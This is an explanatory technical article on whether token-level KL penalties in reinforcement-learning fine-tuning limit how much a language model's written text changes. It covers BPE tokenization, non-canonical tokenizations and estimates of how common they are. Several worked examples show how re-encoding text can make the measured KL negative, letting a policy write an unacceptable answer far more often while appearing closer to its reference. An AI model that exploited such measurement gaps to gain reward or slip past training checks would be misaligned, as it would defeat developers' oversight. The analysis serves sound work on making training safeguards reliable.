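# Do KL penalties measured on tokens constrain the text a language model writes?

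## What is a KL penalty, and why does it matter that one text can be tokenized in many ways?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they score the responses it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty is a term they add to the training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen model, usually a copy made before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Users read text, and the training scores mostly depend on text too. But the penalty compares probabilities of tokens, the chunks in which the model handles text, and the same text can be split into tokens in many ways.

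### From text to tokens and back

A string is the text a reader sees, represented as a sequence of characters or bytes. A language model instead reads and writes token IDs, which are numbers that each identify a chunk of text (a token) in the model's fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words take several. A program called the tokenizer converts between strings and token sequences.

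Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* gives an example with a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The most frequent pair is "u" and "g", which occurs 20 times, so the first merge creates the token "ug". The second merges "u" and "n", which occur together 16 times, into "un". The third merges "h" and "ug", which occur together 15 times, into "hug". Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2's vocabulary consists of the 256 possible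 bytes, 50,000 merged chunks and one end-of-text marker. Newer vocabularies are larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2 and 262,144 for Gemma-3.

A tokenizer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a string into tokens by splitting it into characters (or bytes) and applying the merges in the order the tokenizer learned them. With the three merges above, "bug" becomes "b" + "ug", and "hugs" becomes "hug" + "s". The encoder always gives the same tokens for the same string. The decoder turns tokens back into a string by looking up the chunk for each number and joining the chunks together.

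The decoder accepts any sequence of tokens, including sequences the encoder would never produce, so different sequences can decode to the same text. For example, "h" + "ug" + "s" and "h" + "u" + "g" + "s" both decode to "hugs". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real vocabulary, that of GPT-2. GPT-2's encoder maps "the" to the single token 1169, but the pairs 83, 258 ("t" + "he") and 400, 68 ("th" + "e") also decode to "the".

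The canonical tokenization of a string is the one token sequence that the encoder produces for it. Any other sequence that decodes to the same string is non-canonical. You can test a sequence by decoding it, encoding the result, and checking whether you get the original sequence back. A canonical tokenization need not be natural or even sensible. GPT-2's encoder splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing", so "Th" + "ing" is non-canonical, though most English speakers would probably prefer it.

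There are also many non-canonical tokenizations. A word of *n* characters can be cut at *n* − 1 places, so there are up to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to tokenize it, depending on which chunks are in the vocabulary. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for the string "Hello, world".

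In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained only on the canonical tokenization of each text. Developers run the whole training corpus through the encoder, which produces only one output per string, so the word "the" never appears as "t" + "he", however large the corpus is. A few developers deliberately include other tokenizations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes randomly splitting some tokens that combine punctuation with a line break. BPE-dropout, one of the techniques compared in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), skips merges at random, which trains the model on varied splits.

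One might expect a model that has never seen a non-canonical sequence to give it probability zero. It cannot. At each step the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability at every step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these next-token probabilities,

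$$\pi(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written. A product of positive numbers is positive. Vieira and colleagues draw the consequence that modern models give every non-canonical sequence some probability, typically a small one. In their "Hello, world" example the canonical tokenization is the most probable of all, which is what one would hope for. But there is only one canonical sequence per string and an exponential crowd of others, so small individual probabilities do not settle how much the others hold between them.

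### What the penalty measures

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and its actions are tokens. The penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen model, called the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential application of this method to language models. The policy started as an exact copy of the reference model, so the divergence between the two was initially zero.

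Training then repeats a loop in which the policy receives a prompt and samples a response, called a rollout. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that checks the final answer. An update then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) stresses that the update should use the exact tokens the policy sampled. If the policy wrote "he" + "llo" where the encoder would have produced the single token "hello", the update should use "he" + "llo". So non-canonical sequences, which ordinary pretraining excludes, can enter training at this stage.

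For two distributions over the same set of possible outputs, the KL divergence from policy to reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\bigl(\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every possible output *y*. It equals the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. This average is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

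Suppose the reference answers a question "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and training moves the policy to 90% "Yes". The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats. If the policy stops answering "No" altogether, the divergence rises only to log 2, about 0.69. It can increase much more when the policy starts doing something the reference hardly ever does. Giving 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference gives one time in a million contributes about 1.15 nats by itself. The difference arises because the divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, which leaves out anything the policy never produces. If the two distributions were swapped, dropping "No" entirely would make the divergence infinite.

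The training objective puts the reward and the divergence together:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here 𝔼 stands for an average, *r* is the reward, 𝒟 is the collection of training prompts, and β is a number that controls how strongly divergence is penalized. The policy that maximizes this has a known form, which Tang and Munos (2025) state for a single prompt in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β). If one response earns one more point of reward than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.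 So any response that is possible under the reference remains possible, and the penalty determines how much reward it needs to become common.

### Why the penalty breaks up into tokens

No one can compute the divergence over whole responses exactly, because there are far too many possible responses to sum over. But it has a structure that makes it easy to estimate from samples (with several estimators to choose from), and the derivation is short. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities under both models, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

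$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Now average both sides over rollouts. The left side becomes the KL of the whole response. On the right, the term for position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*, so whatever the policy writes afterwards drops out. Hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the choice of the next one, and the term becomes the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives

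$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. The equality is exact if the *T* tokens include the one that ends the response and the earlier tokens are drawn from the policy's own distribution.

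Trainers can therefore apply the penalty either once to the finished response or in small parts at every token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two are equivalent as long as the trainer does not discount later tokens relative to earlier ones. The reward is not split across tokens in this way. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), each time step was one BPE token, but the reward model gave a single score to the complete summary.

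In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, and adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 8 nats. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so the divergence averaged about a third of a nat per token. A total of 8 nats means that a typical continuation was around 3,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference.

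### What the penalty is for

In that experiment the reward measured only whether the text was positive, so Ziegler and colleagues expected a policy that maximized it without constraint to produce incoherent continuations. They relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from the reference, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

The penalty also helps keep the reward model's scores meaningful. A reward model is trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores mean little for responses unlike those. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of responding.

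When a program checks the answer, the second danger is smaller, and the penalty is now used less. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training methods, many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and neither do the 2026 recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. In the TMax recipe, for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and its developers set β to zero. Developers still log the divergence in runs where β is zero, and Lambert notes that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Whether the divergence tracks the text matters for this use too.

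Fluency, topic and the range in which a reward model can be trusted all depend on the text. A reward model may take tokens as input, but developers want it to judge the response a person would read, and an answer-checking program usually works on the decoded string. A response that contains dangerous instructions contains them however it is tokenized. But the KL in the formulas above is computed over token sequences, so it counts each tokenization of a string as a separate outcome. Suppose the reference model writes "the" as one token 99% of the time and as "t" + "he" 1% of the time, while the policy uses each tokenization half the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 1.6 nats, even though both models write the same word.

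In this case the penalty penalizes a change that no reader could notice. It would be worse if the text changed while the measured penalty stayed low. This could happen even though the divergence over complete token sequences is never smaller than the divergence over the strings they decode to, because trainers do not always compute the penalty on the tokens that the policy sampled, and a small divergence may still allow a large change in behaviour. If a trainer reports that the policy has stayed close to its reference, how much can we conclude about the text the policy writes?

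## How does divergence over tokens relate to divergence over strings?

A KL divergence computed correctly over token sequences equals the divergence between the two models' strings plus a remainder that is never negative. It can therefore overstate how much a model's text has changed, but it can't understate it. This means a policy can't keep a change in its text from being penalized by writing the new text in unusual tokens. But the proof relies on several conditions that a real trainer may not meet.

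### Splitting the divergence

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A model can write a string *s* through any token sequence that decodes to it, so the probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

$$\bar\pi(s)=\sum_{y:\,\mathrm{dec}(y)=s}\pi(y).$$

Vieira and colleagues define a model's distribution over text in this way. They note that the formula involves only the decoder, not the encoder.

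The token-sequence KL compares π with π<sub>ref</sub> and counts every tokenization separately. The string KL compares the two sums, π̄ and π̄<sub>ref</sub>. To connect them, write the probability of a token sequence as the probability of its string multiplied by the share of that string's probability that falls on this particular tokenization:

$$\pi(y)=\bar\pi(s)\,\pi(y\mid s),\qquad s=\mathrm{dec}(y).$$

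If a model writes "the" as one token 99% of the time and as "t" + "he" 1% of the time, the shares are 0.99 and 0.01. The model does not actually pick a string first and a tokenization afterwards, but the arithmetic holds regardless. The reference factorizes in the same way, so the logarithm of the ratio becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\log\frac{\bar\pi(s)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)}.$$

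Now average over token sequences sampled from the policy. The left side becomes the token-sequence KL. The string ratio depends on *y* only through the string it decodes to, so its average is the string KL. For the ratio of shares, hold the string fixed and average over its tokenizations, which gives the KL between the two models' shares for that string. Then average over strings:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

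We can call the last part the tokenization term. It measures how differently the two models tokenize the same text, averaged over the text the policy writes. The identity is an instance of the chain rule for KL, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) states for any pair of variables. The same rule splits the penalty into per-token terms.

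### Why the tokenization term is never negative

The tokenization term is an average of KL divergences, so it is enough to show that no KL divergence is negative. For any positive number *u*, log *u* is at most *u* − 1. Apply this to the ratio *q*/*p* for two distributions *p* and *q*, summing over the outcomes that *p* allows:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)=\sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i\;\le\;0.$$

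The *p*<sub>*i*</sub> sum to 1 and the *q*<sub>*i*</sub> sum to at most 1, so the result cannot be positive, and the KL cannot be negative. The cancellation in the middle works because the probability that weights each term also appears in its ratio.

It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality. If you apply the same operation to samples from two distributions, the KL between the results is at most the KL between the originals. Here the operation is decoding, and the policy and the reference share a decoder because one usually started as a copy of the other. Kullback and Leibler (1951), who introduced the divergence in *On information and sufficiency*, showed in the same paper that processing a sample cannot increase the information it carries for telling two distributions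 apart. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, extended their results and proved in general form that the information lost equals the conditional information, which in this setting is the tokenization term.

The inequality holds for a large family of measures called *f*-divergences, which includes KL. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, credits Csiszár with extending it to this family. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is also an *f*-divergence. A trainer who replaced KL with another *f*-divergence would have the same guarantee.

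The inequality also applies to anything computed from the text. If a classifier sorts responses into "harmful" and "harmless", the KL between the two models' rates of harmful responses is at most the string KL, which is at most the token-sequence KL.

Kullback and Leibler also showed when the two divergences are equal. In this setting, they are equal exactly when both models divide each string's probability among its tokenizations in the same proportions, for every string the policy writes. Two models that write only canonical tokenizations meet this condition. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, derive the equality for that case and point out that it can fail if one model gives probability to other tokenizations. Real models do this. In the paper's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated one English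 sentence into the same German sentence twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28.

The gap between the two divergences depends on which tokenizations the policy uses. Suppose the reference gives the canonical tokenization 90% of each string's probability. If the policy writes only canonical tokenizations, the tokenization term is log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, regardless of which strings it writes. If it instead writes every string in a tokenization that has 1% of the string's probability under the reference, the term is log 100, about 4.6 nats. So the token-sequence KL is a fairly tight bound on the string KL when the policy stays canonical, and a loose one when it shifts to rare tokenizations.

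### A penalty with no change in the text

In the earlier example of the word "the", the reference splits its probability 0.99 to 0.01 between two tokenizations, and the policy splits it evenly.

Both models write the string with probability 1, so the string KL is 1 × log(1/1) = 0. The token-sequence KL is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}=-0.342+1.956=1.614.$$

All 1.61 nats belong to the tokenization term. With β at 0.1, this reduces the policy's reward by 0.16 points, which is a minor problem. If a trainer adjusts β to hold the total divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did with 8 nats, any divergence from tokenization leaves less room for changing the text.

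A looser bound also makes it harder to compare policies. A policy with a lower token-sequence KL has a lower upper bound on how much its text changes, but its text can still change more than another policy's. In work on canonical generation, for example, Vieira and colleagues study discarding a model's non-canonical outputs and resampling until one is canonical. They prove that this lowers the KL from the training data's token sequences to the model by log(1/*Z*), where *Z* is the canonicality rate, the probability that a whole response is canonical. Chatzi and colleagues, who study a related method that works token by token, caution that an improvement over token sequences does not guarantee one over strings.

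For example, suppose the training data contain strings A and B equally often, always in canonical form. A model also writes each string half the time, but it uses the canonical form of B only half of the times it writes B. Its strings match the data perfectly, so the string KL is 0, while the token-sequence KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.347. Discarding the non-canonical outputs removes a quarter of all responses, all of them B, so the model now writes A two-thirds of the time. The token-sequence KL falls by log(1/0.75), or about 0.288, to 0.059, but the string KL rises from 0 to 0.059.

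### A change in the text that lowers the score

The bound applies to a divergence computed on the tokens the policy sampled. A trainer that keeps only the text of a response no longer has those tokens. To score it, the trainer must encode the text again, as some real pipelines do, and the encoder returns the canonical tokenization whatever the policy actually wrote. The resulting average is the re-encoded KL score:

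$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(c_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_s)}\right],\qquad s=\mathrm{dec}(y),\quad c_s=\mathrm{enc}(s).$$

Here *c*<sub>*s*</sub> is the canonical tokenization of the string that the policy wrote. The formula looks like a KL, and for most rollouts it may use the same tokens that the policy sampled. When the tokens differ, the formula can go wrong, as an invented example shows.

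There are two strings: A, an acceptable answer, and B, an unacceptable one. Each has a canonical and a non-canonical tokenization. Training has not changed how common B's canonical tokenization is, but it has made the non-canonical one very common.

| Token sequence | Reference | Policy | Log of the ratio | Policy × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, canonical | 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.693 | −0.340 |
| A, non-canonical | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
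| B, canonical | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| B, non-canonical | 0.001 | 0.491 | 6.196 | 3.042 |

The last column adds up to the token-sequence KL, about 2.70 nats.

For the string KL, add the two forms of each string. A falls from 0.99 to 0.50, and B rises from 0.01 to 0.50. So the string KL is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.50}{0.01}=1.614.$$

The tokenization term should account for the difference. For A, the canonical share goes from 0.990 in the reference to 0.98 in the policy, a KL of only 0.004. For B, it goes from 0.9 to 0.018, a KL of 2.173. The policy writes each string half the time, so the term averages 1.088. Adding this to the string KL of 1.614 gives 2.70 again for the token-sequence KL, which is larger than the string KL, as the inequality requires. A penalty on the sampled tokens would count both the whole change in text and the shift toward noncanonical tokenizations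 against the policy.

Now compute the re-encoded KL score for the same policy. Half of its responses decode to A. The encoder returns A's canonical form, and the log-ratio there is log(0.49/0.98) = −0.693. The other half decode to B. Nearly all of them were non-canonical when the policy sampled them, but the encoder returns B's canonical form, where the two models agree, and log(0.009/0.009) = 0. The score is therefore

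$$0.5\times(-0.693)+0.5\times 0=-0.347.$$

The policy writes the unacceptable answer fifty times as often as the reference does, yet it scores below 0, which is what an exact copy of the reference would score. If a trainer subtracts β times this negative score from the reward, the policy gets a small bonus for the change. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that unsuitable sampling options can also make the measured KL negative. A policy can then gain reward by pushing the KL further below zero, which may be much easier than learning the task.

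The score cannot be a KL divergence, because its value is −0.35 and a KL divergence is never negative. This value is the exact average for this policy, not the result of an unlucky sample. The earlier proof fails here at the cancellation step. The score weights each string by how often the policy writes it in any form, which is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. But the ratio uses the probabilities of the canonical forms alone, 0.49 and 0.009, which do not cancel against the weights. These probabilities add up to only 0.499, so they do not form a distribution over strings. Vieira and colleagues make the same objection to the common practice of judging a string's probability by its canonical encoding alone, since the resulting probabilities can sum to less than 1.

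The size of the error follows from the definitions. Let κ(*s*) be the share of a string's probability that falls on its canonical form. Then π(*c*<sub>*s*</sub>) = π̄(*s*) κ<sub>π</sub>(*s*), the reference factorizes likewise, and

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\pi}\left[\log\frac{\kappa_{\pi}(s)}{\kappa_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}\right].$$

In the example, the correction is log(0.98/0.990) = −0.010 for A and log(0.018/0.9) = −3.912 for B. The average is −1.961, and adding the string KL of 1.614 gives −0.347.

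Unlike the tokenization term, this correction can have either sign. The score is too low when the policy writes its text less canonically than the reference does, and too high when it writes more canonically. In the earlier example with one string and two tokenizations, the score is log(0.5/0.99) = −0.683 although the text has not changed. Swapping the policy and the reference gives +0.683, so the score can also be positive when the text has not changed. When both models write only canonical tokenizations, the correction is zero and the score equals the string KL, so testing the method on such models will not reveal the problem. For other models, how much the correction matters depends on how often they write non-canonical tokenizations. Chatzi and colleagues measured non-canonical rates between 5% and 29% for two open models on tasks in German.

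### What the bound requires

To rely on the bound, a trainer has to score the full sequence of tokens the policy sampled, estimate the average accurately, and apply the bound only to the prompts on which the penalty was measured.

Scoring the sampled tokens rules out re-encoding the text and also limits where the samples can come from. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that a KL from policy to reference over whole sequences requires samples from the policy. But a trainer can compute an objective written token by token on responses from any source. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that the opposite KL, from reference to policy, requires samples from the reference.

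On a fixed set of responses, the sum of per-token divergences is still never negative, but it no longer limits how far the policy's text can move from the reference model's. Suppose both models begin half their answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and differ only in what they write after "Yes". If every response in the fixed set begins with "No", the measured divergence is zero, however much the models' "Yes" answers differ.

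Sampling settings also affect the measured KL. Top-*k* sampling, which draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, produces responses from a different distribution than the one used to compute the KL. A minimum length does the same by blocking the token that ends a response until the response is long enough. Hugging Face lists both as causes of negative measured KL and advises turning them off during training.

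The full sequence includes the end marker, which *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* treats as one more token in the vocabulary. If the reference stops after its first sentence 1% of the time, the policy stops there half the time, and they are otherwise identical, the KL is 1.61 nats. If the trainer sums the log-ratios of the sampled tokens but leaves out the end marker, responses that stop there contribute nothing, and those that continue contribute log(0.5/0.99) at the next token. The sum then averages −0.34 nats, even though the policy's answers have become much shorter.

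A cap on length causes a milder problem. If a trainer cuts responses off after 1,000 tokens, the KL over those tokens still bounds the KL over the text they decode to, because that text is a function of the tokens. But this bound doesn't cover what the policy would write after the cutoff. Cutting the text instead of the tokens doesn't make the string KL easy to compute. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) explains that the probability that a text begins with certain characters generally differs from the probability of those characters' encoding. For example, a response begins with "th" if the model starts with the token "th" or the token "the".

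The inequality holds for each prompt separately, whereas trainers usually report an average over a collection of prompts. The average limits the divergence on prompts in the collection, since no prompt can contribute a negative amount to offset another, but the limit is weak for rare prompts. If the average is 0.1 nats and one prompt in a thousand asks about explosives, the policy could diverge by up to 100 nats on those prompts. The average doesn't limit divergence on kinds of prompts that are missing from the collection.

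The bound applies to the true average, but a trainer can only estimate that average from a limited number of rollouts. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the simplest estimate, the mean log-ratio over sampled responses, is correct on average but varies widely and can be negative. In the example with strings A and B, 49.1% of rollouts have a log-ratio of 6.20 and the rest have −0.69 or zero. About 7% of batches of four contain none of the large values, which makes the estimate zero or negative. Rarer changes are easier to miss. If the policy does something new in one response out of a thousand, a batch of 100 rollouts will contain no instance of it about nine times out of ten. More rollouts solve this problem for a score computed on the sampled tokens, which converges to 2.70 in the example, but not for the re-encoded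 KL score, which converges to −0.35.

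## How much probability do models give to non-canonical tokenizations?

Published figures differ by a factor of several hundred. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), Dong and Qin found that re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of the tokens their models sampled. The log-losses that Vieira and colleagues report imply that Llama 3.1 8B, when sampled without a prompt, writes about 62% of its responses non-canonically. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of tokens and the second a share of responses, and the studies sampled in different ways.

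### What the studies count

For a single string *s*, the canonical share κ(*s*) is the part of the string's probability that falls on its canonical tokenization.

A per-response rate is the fraction of whole responses that depart from the canonical tokenization anywhere. It equals 1 − *Z*, where *Z* is the canonicality rate. To get *Z* from the shares, weight each string's share by how often the model writes the string:

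$$Z=\sum_s \bar\pi(s)\,\kappa(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar\pi}\big[\kappa(s)\big].$$

The average covers strings that the model itself writes. A study that uses other strings, such as short English sentences, can find shares close to 1 even if the model's *Z* is far lower.

A per-token rate is the fraction of sampled tokens that the encoder would have replaced. If a response of 500 tokens contains one oddly split word, the whole response counts as non-canonical, but only two or three of its tokens do.

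All of these depend on the prompt. Without one, a model may produce any kind of document it saw in training, including program code and text in dozens of languages. A prompt for a short sum in English makes unusual strings much less likely.

### How much of one string's probability is non-canonical?

Summing the probabilities of every tokenization of a long text is infeasible. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The paper's abstract has more than 10<sup>267</sup> tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

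Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations of the string from a second distribution that is easy to sample from, divide each one's probability under the model by its probability under the second distribution, and average these ratios. With enough draws, the average approaches the string's total probability. The likelihood gap, log(1/κ(*s*)), is the logarithm of this total minus the logarithm of the canonical tokenization's probability. It is also the tokenization term when the tested model is the reference and the policy writes the string only canonically. These studies were about evaluating language models, but their results also show how loose the KL bound would be for such a policy.

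In the first of these studies, *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) trained an 18-layer network on English and German news, using a unigram tokenizer instead of BPE. A unigram tokenizer scores every possible tokenization and encodes the text with the best one. Its scores also supplied the second distribution, from which they drew 128 tokenizations of each document. On held-out English news, counting the alternatives lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word) from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the training data, perplexity fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%. Later percentages in this section refer to log-likelihood, in which the same improvement is about 0.36%.

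In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) extended the measurement to models with BPE tokenizers. Their method goes through a text roughly word by word, using the language model to score up to 128 tokenizations of each word and sampling one in proportion to its score. They drew 30 tokenizations for each sequence of 800 tokens. In most cases the gap was no larger than 0.5% of log-likelihood. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 0.30% on news and 0.45% on Wikipedia, but 1.56% on Twitter posts and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.10% in French and Vietnamese, 0.98% in C++ code and 1.31% in Basque.

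Most of the non-canonical tokenizations come from a few words. On Wikipedia, the method chose the canonical tokenization with probability above 0.999 for 90% of words, such as "larger" and "resemble". That probability was below 0.5 for 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls", "brevirostrine" and "semiaquatic".

A gap of half a percent can mean that the canonical tokenization accounts for little of a long string's probability, because the gap in bits grows with length, though it hardly matters for ranking language models, which was Chirkova and colleagues' concern. The 0.45% gap on Wikipedia is 0.0050 bits per character. That is 1 bit over 200 characters, which makes the canonical share one half, and 5 bits over 1,000 characters, which makes it 1/32. BLOOM's gap in French is 0.0008 bits per character, so the canonical share over 1,000 characters is about 57%. These shares are calculated from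 an average of logarithms, and a few passages full of rare words may account for much of that average. But they suggest that the tokenization term need not be negligible for long responses. Five bits is about 3.5 nats, which a policy could add to its divergence by writing such a passage canonically every time.

Geh and colleagues seem at first to find the opposite. They tested Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M, mostly on short strings. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary, and the canonical one gets nearly all the probability. They also lengthened one English sentence word by word, searching for a tokenization more probable than the canonical one, and never found one. For strings from a question-answering dataset, their estimates of the total probability across tokenizations were never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability alone. Given the word-by-word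 results on Wikipedia, one would expect this for short strings of ordinary English.

They also found words for which Gemma prefers a non-canonical tokenization. It gives the canonical tokenization of "tongueless" 47.4% of the word's probability and "tongue" + "less" 51.8%. For the unusual word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu" + "rist" gets 0.04%, while "Hyp" + "no" + "patu" + "rist" gets 99.48%. So when a model writes a particular string, it can be almost certain to use a non-canonical tokenization. For such a string, the re-encoded KL score compares two models on a tokenization that perhaps neither ever produces.

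The estimates may be too low. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) reports that importance sampling often significantly underestimates a string's total probability. The method draws tokenizations from a second distribution, usually the language model itself, restricted at each step to tokens that fit the string. This restricted model can't look ahead, so it may choose a token that fits now but forces an improbable continuation later. When Pohl and colleagues ranked 1,000 tokenizations of the same string by probability under the original model and under the restricted one, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.80. Geh and colleagues used this restricted distribution. The word-by-word method looks ahead to the end of each word and came close to the exact answer on short sentences, so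 this problem probably affects it less.

Pohl and colleagues agree that the canonical tokenization holds most of the probability. Much of the rest goes to tokenizations very similar to it, such as those that only split one of its tokens into two.

### Why do most unprompted samples contain a non-canonical split?

Vieira and colleagues did not set out to publish canonicality rates, but their results contain them. They measured log-loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode a held-out text in canonical form. Then they measured it again for a version of the model conditioned on writing only canonical sequences. The gain from conditioning, log<sub>2</sub>(1/*Z*) bits, is the same for every text, so raising 2 to minus the difference between the two log-losses gives *Z*. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the log-loss falls from 161.5 to 160.1 bits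 per string, so

$$Z=2^{-(161.5-160.1)}=2^{-1.4}\approx 0.38.$$

The same subtraction works for the other models:

| Model | Log-loss, original | Log-loss, canonical only | Difference (bits) | Implied canonicality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 199.1 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 193.1 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 188.2 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 169.7 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
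| Llama 3.2 3B | 165.0 | 164.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 160.1 | 1.4 | 0.38 |

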